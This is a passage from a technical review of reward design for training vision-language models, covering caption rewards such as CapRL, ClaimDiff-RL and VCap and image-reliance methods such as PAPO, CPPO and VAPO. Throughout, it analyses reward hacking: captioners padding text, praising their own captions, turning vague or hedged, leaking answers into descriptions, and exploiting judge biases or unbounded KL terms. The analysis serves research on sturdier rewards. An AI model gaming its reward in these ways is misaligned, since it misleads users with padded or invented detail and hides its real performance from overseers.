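$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer}(c, q_k) = \text{correct option}\right]$$

For a question about a frisbee's colour, a caption that mentions a red frisbee earns the point, but one that mentions only a frisbee probably doesn't.

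The captioner also started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model that filtered the questions, so it could already answer nearly every question if asked directly. It mostly had to learn to mention such details without being asked, which helps to explain why a small model could improve so much without new visual knowledge.

The researchers compared this reward with two judge models that scored whole captions. They tested the results with Prism, a procedure in which a text-only model answers benchmark questions from the caption alone. These are averages over eleven benchmarks:

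| Captioner | Prism average |
|---|---|
| Untrained, 3 billion parameters | 39.9 |
| Trained with UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4 |
| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 |
| Trained with CapRL's questions | 48.3 |
| Untrained, 72 billion parameters | 48.3 |

Training exploited a length bias in each judge. UnifiedReward scored short captions higher, probably because it had learned from the brief captions in image-generation datasets, and the captioner's output shrank until it was little more than the word "description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored long captions higher, and the captioner learned to write irrelevant passages, including claims that its own caption was high quality.

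This is a real advantage for the questions, but it is smaller than the table suggests, because Prism is almost the same procedure as CapRL's reward, with an answering model from the same family, and both judges were small. In a more independent test, Xing and colleagues had their captioner describe the images in two existing datasets again, then trained new vision-language models on either the old or the new captions. The new captions raised the average score on twelve ordinary image benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7 for one dataset and from 57.1 to 59.9 for the other.

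Training on leaky questions lowered scores only slightly. A question leaks its answer when the text-only model can get it right whatever the caption contains, like a question about the colour of a banana. Xing and colleagues trained one captioner on 20,000 examples that had passed a filter for such questions and another on 20,000 that had failed it. The second scored 1.1 points lower on average. On InfoVQA, a test about infographics, the second scored 58.9 and the first 60.2, compared with 40.2 for the untrained model. The filter was strict, so many of the rejected questions leaked only slightly. GRPO also limits the damage. If the text-only model answers a question correctly with every caption, all the rewards in the group rise equally, and GRPO cancels the increase when it subtracts the group's mean, so the check is mostly wasted rather than harmful.

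### One question is nearly enough

Checking more facts per image added little to benchmark scores when Xing and colleagues trained a captioner on 20,000 images. The average over five Prism benchmarks rose from 40.6 before training to 48.0 with one question per image, and to 48.5 with either two or three. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, extended the method to video with similar results. The average rose from 39.7 to 45.2 with one question per video, and to 46.5 with either four or eight.

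One question per image works well because the captioner has no access to the question when it writes the caption. Over thousands of images, the questions cover signs, colours, counts and positions, so the best policy is to describe all of them every time. A designer who wants broad captions therefore needs varied questions across the training set more than a long list for each image.

Timing was a partial exception. On TimeLens-Bench, which tests whether a caption places events at the right moment in a video, the score rose from 10.4 to 17.0 with one question and to 19.4 with four. Any single question may not be about when events happen, so using fewer questions gives the model less practice at timestamps.

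Xing and colleagues also varied how many times the reward sampled a question. Going from one sample to four raised the image average from 47.3 to 48.4 and the video average from 43.9 to 46.0. Eight samples did no better than four. When an image has only three questions, many of the extra samples repeat a question with its options in a new order. These repeats correct for the answering model's bias towards certain option positions but don't check any new facts.

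All of these scores measure how much a caption covers. A captioner could do well on every one of them while also inventing details.

### Padding

A longer caption can answer more questions, and the accuracy reward subtracts nothing for repetition or waffle. A reward that counted expected keywords would have the same weakness. When Yang and colleagues trained without a limit, captions kept growing until more than 30% of responses were cut off for length. They added a term that depends on the number of tokens $\ell$:

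$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell \le 2048 \\ 1 - \dfrac{\ell - 2048}{1024} & \text{if } 2048 < \ell \le 3072 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > 3072 \end{cases}$$

A caption of 2,560 tokens thus gets half of the length reward. With this term, caption length settled into a stable range and the model generated training responses about 9% faster. Video scores stayed about the same, so the question-based reward had evidently encouraged a lot of text that did not improve these scores.

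The term is a ceiling, though. A caption can run to 2,048 tokens, which is well over a thousand words, before padding costs anything. The term also ignores content, so an invented detail costs no more than a true one. On two video captioning benchmarks, Dream-1K and CaReBench, Yang and colleagues measured recall (the share of reference details that the caption includes) and precision (the share of the caption's details that hold up):

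| Benchmark | Recall before → after | Precision before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

Recall rose a lot and precision fell on all three. Yang and colleagues argue that part of the fall is an artefact, since a denser caption includes true details that the reference lacks. They had already relaxed the matching on Dream-1K to allow for plausible extra details, and they accept that longer captions also sometimes include invented ones. The trade is probably good for someone who wants a searchable description of a video, but it may not be for someone who relies on the caption because they can't see the video.

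### Details that no question covers

In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem develop during training on images. Late in the run, the question-based reward kept rising while the captions' correctness dropped markedly. This is over-optimisation, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Questions written from a picture could cover every object in it and still miss every object the caption invents, because the question writer has no reason to ask about, say, a dog that isn't there.

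They separate two qualities. If $B_x$ is the set of facts in the image and $B_y$ the set of facts in the caption, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_x|}, \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_y|}$$

If a photograph contains 20 facts and a caption makes 12 true statements and 3 false ones, the caption's completeness is 0.6 (12/20) and its correctness is 0.8 (12/15). If the captioner adds 6 true statements and 6 false ones, completeness rises to 0.9 and correctness falls to 0.67. A reward based only on questions about the image would rise even though the caption had become less accurate.

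Nobody can list all the facts in a photograph, so Tang and colleagues approximate completeness and correctness. For completeness, several vision-language models write about ten questions per image, and a judge answers them from the caption. For correctness, the method splits the caption into short claims, and a judge that sees the image scores up to five of them. The total reward weights correctness at 0.95 and completeness at 0.05. The effective imbalance is smaller than these weights suggest, because false claims are rare and correctness scores therefore vary less from one caption to the next.

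On an evaluation that checks captions claim by claim, the published CapRL model scored 66.91, compared with 67.77 for the model it started from. Tang and colleagues' own captioner rose from 70.19 to 70.57, and its Prism average rose from 50.05 to 52.80. Correctness changed by less than a point in both models. On a different test, Yang and colleagues report that question-based training raised factuality from 79.3 to 80.5 and coverage from 59.3 to 73.7. On still images, the question-based reward greatly improved coverage and left correctness roughly unchanged. Losses are clearer in the video results and late in long runs.

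Tang and colleagues also trained with each half of the reward alone. These are the scores on charts (ChartQA) and on images of text (OCRBench):

| Training reward | Charts: coverage | Charts: correctness | Text: coverage | Text: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.00 | 64.53 | 50.16 | 82.32 |
| Completeness only | 74.56 | 65.84 | 47.90 | 81.93 |
| Correctness only | 71.60 | 68.11 | 40.45 | 83.55 |
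| Both | 75.12 | 66.72 | 55.34 | 83.09 |

When the reward checked only correctness, coverage on images of text fell by almost ten points, which is the clearest failure. The safest way to avoid a false claim about small print is to leave it out. Only the combined reward improved all four scores by a clear margin, but the researchers' conclusion that a single reward can't make captions both complete and correct is too strong, because on charts each half alone improved both qualities. Text coverage also fell under the completeness reward, which is odd because that reward favours coverage. The drop may be noise or the result of a poor match between the questions and the test.

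The correctness judge is another weak point because it is Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model as the untrained captioner. If that model misreads a logo, it may write the error into the caption and then approve it. ViCrit avoids this problem by training a model to find a false detail planted in a caption, so the correct answer is known in advance.

### One overall score or a list of errors

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) offers the cleanest comparison because it keeps the judge, training images and starting model the same and changes how the judge's verdict becomes a reward. The judge is Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, a much stronger model than CapRL's judge. In the baseline, it scores the caption against the image from 0 to 10, with or without a reference caption. In the alternative, it lists each difference between the caption and the reference, checks it against the image, and records any error, with a severity,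 against the caption, the reference or both.

With $D$ differences, weighted error totals $E_A$ for the caption and $E_B$ for the reference, and a highest severity weight of $w_{\max}$, the two versions of the reward are

$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{w_{\max} D}, \qquad R_{\text{own}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{w_{\max} D}$$

The default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6, rising with the severity of the error. Suppose the judge finds ten differences. The caption has two errors of the highest severity and one of the lowest, so $E_A$ is 4.2. The reference has one error of middle severity, so $E_B$ is 1.25. The relative reward is then about 0.41, and the other reward is about 0.74.

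The model had 32 billion parameters and had first learned to imitate long captions. These are its scores on Capability, a captioning benchmark, and its average on five sets of ordinary visual questions:

| Reward | Captioning average | Counting objects | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| Overall score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 60.1 |
| Overall score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 61.3 |
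| Listed errors, relative to the reference | 71.5 | 49.8 | 63.5 |
| Listed errors, caption's own only | 69.3 | 45.6 | 60.7 |

When the reward was an overall score, captions quickly became shorter. They made fewer false statements but left more out, while the training reward rose fast. Even a strong judge finds little to object to in a vague caption. The relative version, which compares each caption with a reference, kept captions long because a caption earns credit wherever the reference is wrong and the caption is not.

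This suggests that separate checks resist this kind of exploitation, but they don't always do better. When the reward counted only the caption's own errors, the model did slightly worse on visual questions than when it was trained with an overall score and a reference. A reference also helped the overall score a good deal, so some of the benefit comes from telling the judge where to look.

In a separate measurement, Gemini checked one model's captions of 160 images against human-written captions and found 1.52 false statements and 0.80 omissions per image. Without the human captions, it found only 0.97 and 0.44 in the same model's captions. The judge evidently misses many errors unless something points to them.

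Listing errors also lets a designer choose which kind of error to accept, a trade-off that is still present but hidden in an overall score. With the relative reward, weighting all severities equally led to 2.18 false statements and 0.49 omissions per image. The default weights gave 1.60 and 0.76, and steeper weights gave 1.32 and 0.92, so no setting was best on both counts.

Gemini also did the counting in this evaluation, so it could miss any quirk of Gemini's that the captioner had learned to exploit. Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's verdicts and agreed with 87%. GPT-5.2's counts correlated only moderately with Gemini's, at 0.54 for false statements and 0.33 for omissions. This agreement is good enough to compare averages, but it leaves many individual errors that training could exploit.

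### How many errors a reference can catch

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, use a similar arrangement, in which a judge compares the caption with a reference and settles each disagreement by looking at the image. It gives separate scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and quality of writing. They also calculate what such a check should be able to catch. Imagine that the image has $N$ places where a fact could stand, the reference fills $m$ of them, and the caption has $e$ false details at random places. The check catches a false detail only where the reference also has a fact. The chance that all the false details escape is

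$$P(\text{all escape}) = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

With 20 places and three false details, the caption's chance of passing is 0.40 if the reference has five facts and 0.11 if it has ten, so a reward that checks more facts catches more errors. Lu and colleagues go further and conclude that even a short reference pushes the captioner towards the ideal caption, only more slowly, because adding a false detail always lowers the chance of passing.

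That conclusion holds only if the reference is a random sample of the facts, and real references aren't. Caption writers, human or machine, tend to mention the main objects and skip the same kinds of background detail. If references never mention the books on a shelf, the reward won't penalise an invented book title, however many captions the judge reads. Training that rewards captions for seeming complete could therefore teach a captioner to put its guesses in such places.

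On images, training an 8-billion-parameter captioner with this reward, using references from an existing model, raised its factuality on the CapMAS benchmark from 76.25 to 81.48 and its coverage from 71.30 to 73.95. Lu and colleagues then had this captioner write new references and trained again from the original model, which raised factuality to 86.42 and coverage to 74.18. On another benchmark, DecapBench, the second round raised recall from 58.83 to 60.92 but lowered precision from 87.80 to 86.42, still above the untrained model's 82.73.

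Video was harder still. On VCapsBench, the share of questions that the captions addressed rose from 71.7% to 83.6% after the second round. But the share of those answers that contradicted the video also rose, from 11.8% to 13.7%, even though the reward scored correctness directly. When Lu and colleagues compared captions from different models, the reward's scores and human judgements agreed on the winner in 61.1% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. A reward that agrees this weakly with people can still improve captions on average, as it did here, but its scores and human judgements can diverge widely.

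### When the model knows the question

CapRL hides the questions from the captioner. Two methods for training visual reasoning use a similar reward, but the model sees the question before describing the image. *Visionary-R1* (2025) has the model describe the image, reason and then answer, with extra reward if the description alone is enough to reach the right answer. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), which introduced Vision-SR1, has the model write a description that should make the image unnecessary. The same model then tries to answer from the description alone, and success earns a reward on top of the usual one for a correct final answer.

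Both methods are meant to stop the model from ignoring the picture. But a description that only has to support one known question can be as short as the answer itself. Asked for the angle at B in a diagram, the model can write "a triangle whose angle at B is 40 degrees", whether it measured, calculated or guessed the number. The text-only attempt then copies that number.

If every rollout writes the answer into its description, the extra reward always matches the ordinary one. A group that would have earned 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 now earns 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, and GRPO's normalisation turns both into the same advantages, so the extra reward has no effect. Before every rollout does this, the extra reward can do harm. Suppose two rollouts both reach the right answer, but the first describes the lengths and angles accurately and the second writes the answer into its description. If the text-only attempt makes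 an arithmetic error when working from the accurate description, the first rollout earns 1 and the second earns 2, so training favours the leak.

Deleting the answer from the description would be a weak defence, because the model could write "twice 20 degrees" instead. It would be safer to have the model write the description before it sees the question, as in CapRL, or to test the same description on other questions about the image. A description that contains only one angle would fail on those questions.

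### Extra terms as extra targets

Each added reward term may give training one more thing to exploit, and the history of these rewards offers some support for this concern. CapRL's questions led to padded captions, so Yang and colleagues added a length term. Lu and colleagues score writing quality partly to penalise self-praise in captions, such as a claim to have described everything.

*ClaimDiff-RL* needed several such fixes. A caption that hedges with "possibly" or "a cat or a dog" makes few definite errors, so the reward shrinks once hedges exceed a small allowance. A very short caption might earn full marks because the judge finds no differences to list, so such captions get a neutral reward instead. The judge also counts repetition as an error. According to the paper, separate checks make failures easier to diagnose but don't eliminate reward hacking.

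Its formula could also be exploited, because the reward divides errors by the number of differences, so harmless extra differences dilute them. In the example above, the caption earned 0.74 with ten differences. If it added ten true but trivial details that the reference lacked, and the judge listed them all, the same errors would lower the reward by half as much, and it would rise to 0.87. Nobody has reported whether models learn to exploit this in training. Either dilution or better coverage could explain the longer captions under the relative reward, and counting the trivial details in them would help to tell which.

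The objection is much weaker as an argument for simple rewards. The rewards that failed worst here were single scores from a judge, with no separate terms to exploit. Captions shrank to almost nothing under one judge, filled with self-praise under another, and became vague under Gemini. With a single score, the model can still exploit the judge's preferences, which the designer can't adjust.

A new reward term seems to help if it makes the existing exploit less rewarding. A captioner rewarded only for completeness gains by saying more, while one rewarded only for correctness gains by saying less. Combining the two leaves fewer easy gains, because invented details lower the correctness score and omissions lower the completeness score. A description reward doesn't discourage guessing in this way if the model can satisfy it by copying its answer. CapRL++ has a similarly weak term for video,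 which rewards well-formed timestamps in chronological order. A caption with one valid but invented timestamp would earn the full reward for that term. The incentive to get the times right comes from the questions about when things happen.

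## Can reliance on the image be rewarded directly?

Training with an accuracy reward can produce much of the usual gain even without images. Designers can build tasks that need the picture, but that rules out many existing questions. Several research groups have instead kept the ordinary questions and added an incentive to use the image. They compare the probabilities the model gives to the words of each response when it sees the real image and when it sees a damaged copy. If the probabilities barely change, the response probably came from the text of the question. Training favours responses whose probabilities change a lot.

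### PAPO's objective, term by term

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, introduced PAPO, which later methods use as their point of comparison. They first examined 200 mistakes from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL that they had trained with GRPO, and traced 67% of them to misreading the picture, for example attaching a label to the wrong side of a figure. PAPO keeps the accuracy reward and adds three terms to what GRPO maximises:

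$$J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{mask}}) - \eta_1 H(\pi) - \eta_2 H(\pi_{\text{mask}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability distribution over its output when it sees the real image. For $\pi_{\text{mask}}$, the same model rescores the same response with a large share of the image hidden, typically a random 60% of its patches. The KL divergence between the two is

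$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{mask}}) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{mask}}(z)}$$

This term has a positive sign, unlike GRPO's own KL penalty, so the objective rewards larger values of it, weighted by $\gamma$. The last two terms penalise entropy, $H$, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one next word and grows as the model spreads probability over more words.

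Suppose a model must choose between "red" and "blue" to describe a car that is blue in a photograph. It assigns "red" a probability of 0.9 without the image and "blue" a probability of 0.9 with it. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero if the image did not change the probabilities.

These terms don't depend on how rollouts compare with each other. If all five answers in a group are wrong, every accuracy advantage is zero, but the KL term still pushes the model to make those answers depend more on the image.

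### Why training collapsed

The accuracy reward can't exceed 1, but the KL divergence has no maximum. Suppose the model still answers "blue" with probability 0.9 when given the real photograph of the car, and training changes only its answers to the damaged one. If the probability of "blue" for the damaged photograph falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the divergence rises from 1.76 to 3.82. At 0.001 it is 5.89. The KL term keeps increasing the reward as the answers to the damaged photograph get stranger, even though the answer to the real one is no better. Because the same weights produce both, pushing the answers to the damaged photograph towards nonsense can also ruin the answers to the real one.

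The paper's printed formula for estimating this term makes the problem worse. It uses $r - \ln r - 1$, where $r$ is the response's probability with the real image divided by its probability with the masked one. For responses sampled with the real image, the standard estimator uses the inverse ratio. In the car example, the printed version averages 5.35 instead of 1.76. When the masked probability of "blue" falls to 0.01, it averages about 76 instead of 3.82. If the code follows the printed formula, that would help explain why such small weights were dangerous.

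For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average score over the benchmarks depended on $\gamma$ like this:

| $\gamma$ | 0 (GRPO) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 47.92 | 48.55 | 49.26 | 49.92 | 34.38 |

Doubling the best setting to 0.04 caused collapse even with the entropy terms. The 7-billion-parameter model was more sensitive. Without the entropy terms, it collapsed at 0.02 and began to fill its reasoning with unrelated words. Hiding the whole image instead of part of it also made collapse happen sooner.

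Wang and colleagues call this hacking of the KL term, but they also report that the term dropped sharply during the collapse, along with the accuracy reward. In reward hacking, the proxy should keep rising. Although the KL term caused the collapse, the final stage looks more like training breaking down than like a model exploiting its objective, unless they were plotting the term as a loss, with its sign reversed.

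Both entropies rose as the collapse unfolded, which suggested penalising them to prevent it. On the 7-billion-parameter model, penalising both entropies prevented the collapse and gave an average of 61.66, compared with 58.78 for GRPO. Penalising only the real-image entropy gave 61.12, and strengthening GRPO's existing KL penalty gave 60.42. Penalising only the masked-image entropy delayed the collapse without preventing it.

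### How large are the gains?

Wang and colleagues tested PAPO on top of GRPO and on top of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and resamples groups that give no signal:

| Model | Algorithm | Without PAPO's terms | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | GRPO | 47.92 | 49.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | GRPO | 46.84 | 49.30 |
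| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | DAPO | 52.40 | 55.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | DAPO | 55.01 | 63.16 |

The paper's headline relative gain of 17.5% comes from the last row, where the DAPO run had itself collapsed late in training. The gains over GRPO are a better guide, but much of them comes from one test, counting objects in synthetic scenes, where accuracy at 7 billion parameters rose from 73.94 to 89.81. Without that test, the average gain falls from 2.9 points to about 1.3.

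In *CPPO*, Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage for PAPO over GRPO on seven benchmarks, with no separate counting test. PAPO led by 0.3 points at 3 billion parameters (38.1 against 37.8) and 0.1 at 7 billion (46.8 against 46.7). The researchers were promoting a rival method, but they used the same training data and say their settings matched PAPO's.

Wang and colleagues also repeated their analysis of mistakes and found 30.5% fewer perception errors after PAPO training, a more direct measure of what the method is meant to improve than average accuracy. They also ran a useful check for misplaced reliance by attaching images of random noise to text-only questions. PAPO's models did about as well as the GRPO models or better, so they hadn't learned to rely on images regardless of content.

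### Entropy instead of KL divergence

Hou, Li and colleagues, in *VES-RFT*, reward the model when seeing the image makes it more certain. A third-party summary of *VES-RFT* gives the reward as

$$r_{\text{VES}} = \max\bigl(0,\; H(\text{no image}) - H(\text{with image})\bigr)$$

where the entropies cover a small set of possible decisions, such as yes and no. This reward has a ceiling, because the entropy of two options can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It can't pay without limit for ever stranger blind answers.

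But it misses the blue car completely. A distribution of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats whichever colour comes first, so the drop is zero. The image reversed the model's answer, which is about the clearest sign of reliance one could ask for, and the reward is nothing. Three versions of the example show where the two measures agree and where they don't:

| Probability of "blue" without → with image | KL divergence | Entropy reward |
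|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 → 0.9 | 1.76 | 0 |
| 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |

They agree exactly when the model has no preference without the image. In the last row, the photograph may be too dark to show the colour clearly. The model rightly becomes less sure, and the entropy reward does not capture that either.

The summary justifies the entropy drop as a stand-in for mutual information, the average amount of information the image gives the model about the answer. Averaged over many images, the entropy drop (before negative values are cut off) equals the KL divergence, provided that the model's prediction without the image matches the average of its predictions with images. This equality holds only on average, but training rewards one image at a time, and the images that contradict a strong expectation matter most for shortcuts.

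Combining the measures doesn't necessarily help. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the size of the entropy change by a bounded variant of the KL divergence. The bound removes the incentive to increase the divergence indefinitely, but the car still scores zero because one factor is zero.

Using the reward inside GRPO creates another problem. For yes-or-no questions, the supplementary materials for *VES-RFT* calculate the entropies from the model's probabilities for the first word of the answer. Those probabilities are the same for every rollout in a group, so every rollout gets the same entropy reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it. For captions the calculation depends on the words of each caption, so the reward can distinguish one rollout from another. The ablation in the summary fits this. These are results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with accuracy on questions about whether an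 object is present, and the share of captions that mention an object that isn't there:

| Reward | Yes-or-no accuracy | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.04 | 55.6 |
| Entropy drop only | 84.86 | 51.0 |
| Correctness only | 86.03 | 47.6 |
| Both | 86.96 | 42.8 |

Adding the entropy reward to the correctness reward gained 0.9 points on the yes-or-no questions and 4.8 on captions.

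Using the same correctness check in training and evaluation is more likely to hide reward hacking than to help prevent it, which is what the supplement claims it does. Anything that wrongly raises the reward will raise the test score too. The caption check, for instance, subtracts the rate of invented objects from 1, so a caption that names no objects gets the maximum score. Training doesn't seem to have made the models leave out many more objects. On AMBER, another test of captions, LLaVA's captions covered 50.6% of real objects, down from 51.6%.

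### Sensitive and wrong

Neither measure takes the correct answer into account. Suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 0.1 without the image and 0.9 when shown the blue car. The divergence is 1.76 nats, the same as when the model read the colour correctly. The entropy reward can also reward a mistake, if the model goes from undecided without the image to confidently wrong with it.

The opposite error also happens. A model that is shown a yellow banana and answers "yellow" may have used the image carefully, but it would have given the same answer without it, so the image changes little and the sensitivity reward is small. The model can raise the reward by getting worse at guessing the colour of bananas without the image. This does not reduce its accuracy on questions with pictures, but the model loses true and useful knowledge.

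Xu's penalty on video answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled had the same weakness. PAPO and VES-RFT combine the sensitivity term with a correctness reward, so a wrong answer still loses reward. But PAPO adds the two terms, and when every answer in the group is wrong, only the sensitivity term is left. Later methods link the two more closely.

### Giving more credit to image-dependent words

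GRPO gives every word of a response the same advantage, although few of the words depend on the image. In "the base is 10 cm, so the area is half of 10 times 6", the two lengths may come from the image, and the rest is grammar and arithmetic. In *Not All Tokens See Equally*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) propose PGPO, which shifts credit towards the words that need the image.

At each token, PGPO measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the image. It compresses this with a logarithm so that extreme values don't dominate, then rescales it within the response to a score $I$ between 0 and 1. Tokens that score below 0.4 get a reduced weight of $I/0.4$, and the weight rises from 1 to 3 as the score rises from 0.4 to 1. PGPO then scales the weights to add up to the number of tokens and multiplies each token's advantage by its weight. For example, if one token in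 a ten-token response scores 1, eight score 0.1 and one scores 0, the first gets six times its usual advantage, each of the eight gets half, and the last gets none.

Because the weights multiply the advantage, they don't reward image dependence by itself. Training reinforces image-dependent words more strongly than other words when the response is correct, and suppresses them more strongly when it is wrong. When every rollout is wrong, the advantages are zero, and multiplying them by the weights leaves them at zero. This weighting therefore removes the open-ended incentive in PAPO.

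It also means that PGPO doesn't directly reward looking at the image. The scores are relative to the rest of the response, so some token will score 1 and get the largest boost even if the response hardly used the image. Ye and colleagues do show that the scores pick out sensible words. Numbers and geometric terms had higher divergences than function words, and in captions, words for real objects had higher divergences on average than words for invented ones. This is encouraging, but an invented object often comes from language habits, which a low divergence should reveal, while a misread number comes from the image and may well have a high divergence.

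PGPO's average gain of 18.7% is relative to models that had no reinforcement learning, so most of it could come from ordinary training on correct answers.

### Harmful and harmless changes

Rezaei and colleagues object that PAPO's term is unbounded and that it strengthens misreadings, because it applies to wrong responses as well as right ones. Their method, CPPO, makes two altered copies of each image. One loses information, through masking 80% of it or cropping to 30%. The other keeps it, with a slight rotation or a change of colour. The output should change for the first and stay the same for the second. With $D^-$ and $D^+$ for the KL divergences from the original output in the two cases, the loss for a token is

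$$L = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{(D^+ - D^-)/\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. This can't fall below zero, so the incentive fades. With $\tau = 1$ and $D^+ = 0.1$, the loss is 0.17 when $D^-$ is 1.76, as for the car. It is 0.02 when $D^-$ is 3.82 and 0.003 when $D^-$ is 5.89. The second jump in divergence is as large as the first but is worth almost nothing.

CPPO applies this loss only to responses that score above their group's average, and within them only to the tokens whose entropy rises most when the image loses information. Selecting tokens this way can miss those that depend on the image but whose entropy doesn't change. The word "blue" has the same entropy with and without the picture, so CPPO would probably leave it out.

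The researchers checked their alterations on an untrained 7-billion-parameter model. The harmless ones lowered its average accuracy from 42.1 to between 40.7 and 41.4, and the harmful ones to 26.3 and 27.3. They then varied the share of selected tokens in training runs on Geometry3K:

| Share of tokens | None (GRPO) | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 34.7 | 31.6 | 37.0 | 38.6 | 36.6 | 36.2 |

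Applying the loss to the most image-dependent half of the tokens worked best, which supports being selective. But applying it to only the top 5% was worse than not using it at all. This may be because the loss, in the paper's algorithm listing, is averaged over the selected tokens, so each token counts for more when fewer are selected. Accuracy also depended on the loss weight, peaking at 38.6 with a weight of 0.02 and falling to 35.2 at 0.04, still slightly above GRPO.

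On the larger training set, CPPO scored 40.0 at 3 billion parameters and 48.2 at 7 billion, leads of 2.2 and 1.5 points over GRPO. CPPO took 39% more training time, so for a fair comparison Rezaei and colleagues also trained the smaller GRPO model for twice as long. That model reached 39.5 on four of the benchmarks, compared with 40.5 for CPPO. All these figures measure accuracy. They show that a stronger loss eventually stops helping, but not whether the model learned to see better or only to react more sharply to damaged images.

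### Ignoring words that react to noise

A word can also depend on the image for a bad reason. If adding a barely visible speckle to the car photograph changes the answer, the model is reacting to particular pixel values and not to the car. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, therefore measure two KL divergences for each token. $S$ compares the original image with a heavily masked one, and $S'$ compares it with a copy that has tiny random noise. Apart from a small constant, their score is simply

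$$\max(0,\, S - S')$$

If masking changes the model's prediction for the word "blue" by 1.76 nats and noise changes it by 0.10, the score is the difference, 1.66. If noise instead changes it by 1.80, more than masking does, the score is zero. An S-shaped curve turns the scores into weights between 0.1 and 4. These weights multiply the advantage, much as in PGPO.

At 7 billion parameters, the full method averaged 62.5. Removing the noise penalty lowered the average to 61.2, and removing the S-shaped curve lowered it to 60.2. The version without the curve beats PAPO on top of DAPO, which averaged 59.6, by only 0.6 points. That comparison is more informative than the one Li and colleagues stress, in which both reduced versions beat DAPO's 50.6, because that DAPO model's eight scores match those of PAPO's collapsed DAPO run to the first decimal place.

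The method is also sensitive to where the curve's midpoint is set. The midpoint depends on a percentile of the scores, and changing that percentile from the 25th to the 40th cut the average from 61.9 to 47.2, not far above the untrained model's 42.4. The researchers say that removing the noise penalty increases hallucination in long reasoning, but the ablation reports only benchmark accuracy. A misreading that stays the same when noise is added would still pass the noise test.

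### Keeping the image in mind during long reasoning

Models may start by using the image and then neglect it as they write. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three reasoning models at various points and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose during the early reasoning, then levelled off or declined. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on the image, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak.

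For Vision-R1, one of the models studied, 55% of wrong answers were attributed to misperception and 33% to faulty logic. The model had answered 32% of the misperceived questions correctly at some earlier point. That 32% is inflated, because a model that gets many chances to answer will sometimes be right by luck.

Attention to the image also fell as the text grew longer. Attention is an imperfect measure of how much a model uses the image, but showing the image again at intervals scored about 1.5 points higher than normal reasoning, which supports the view that models use the image less as they write more. Zhang's image swaps also suggested that models mostly follow what they have already written.

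Their training method, VAPO, interrupts each response at 20 random points and asks the model whether a statement about the image is true. GPT-5 writes the statements from the image alone, half of them true and half false. The model's share of correct judgements becomes a reward, with more weight on later interruptions:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] \cdot R_{\text{perception}}$$

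Unlike the sensitivity measures, this reward depends on whether the model is right about the picture. The model can earn it only when its final answer is correct, because otherwise it could collect the reward by writing almost no reasoning and judging the statements soon after seeing the image.

The condition doesn't remove that incentive entirely. When all five rollouts are correct, only the perception reward separates them, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the factor of 0.1, as it can cancel the discount on partly solved jigsaws. The judgements therefore drive a full-sized update on easy questions, and a rollout with very short reasoning may score highest.

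VAPO averaged 51.1 on six mathematical tests and 63.1 on four general ones, compared with 49.1 and 59.9 for Vision-R1, the best of the other open models. Those models were trained differently, so the ablation, which varied the number of interruptions, is more informative. With no interruptions, the method is plain GRPO. Average accuracy over the ten tests rose quickly as interruptions were added and levelled off near 20. Giving extra weight to later interruptions also helped, up to a point. Accuracy no longer declined towards the end of the reasoning.

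This is good evidence that the interruptions help, but they may not work by making the model look at the image again. GPT-5 writes the statements without seeing the question, which is meant to stop the model from judging them from its reasoning. But if a response begins by describing the whole picture, the model could check many of the statements against that description. Hiding the image at each interruption would show how often it does this.

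## When does rewarding stated visual evidence make a model worse?

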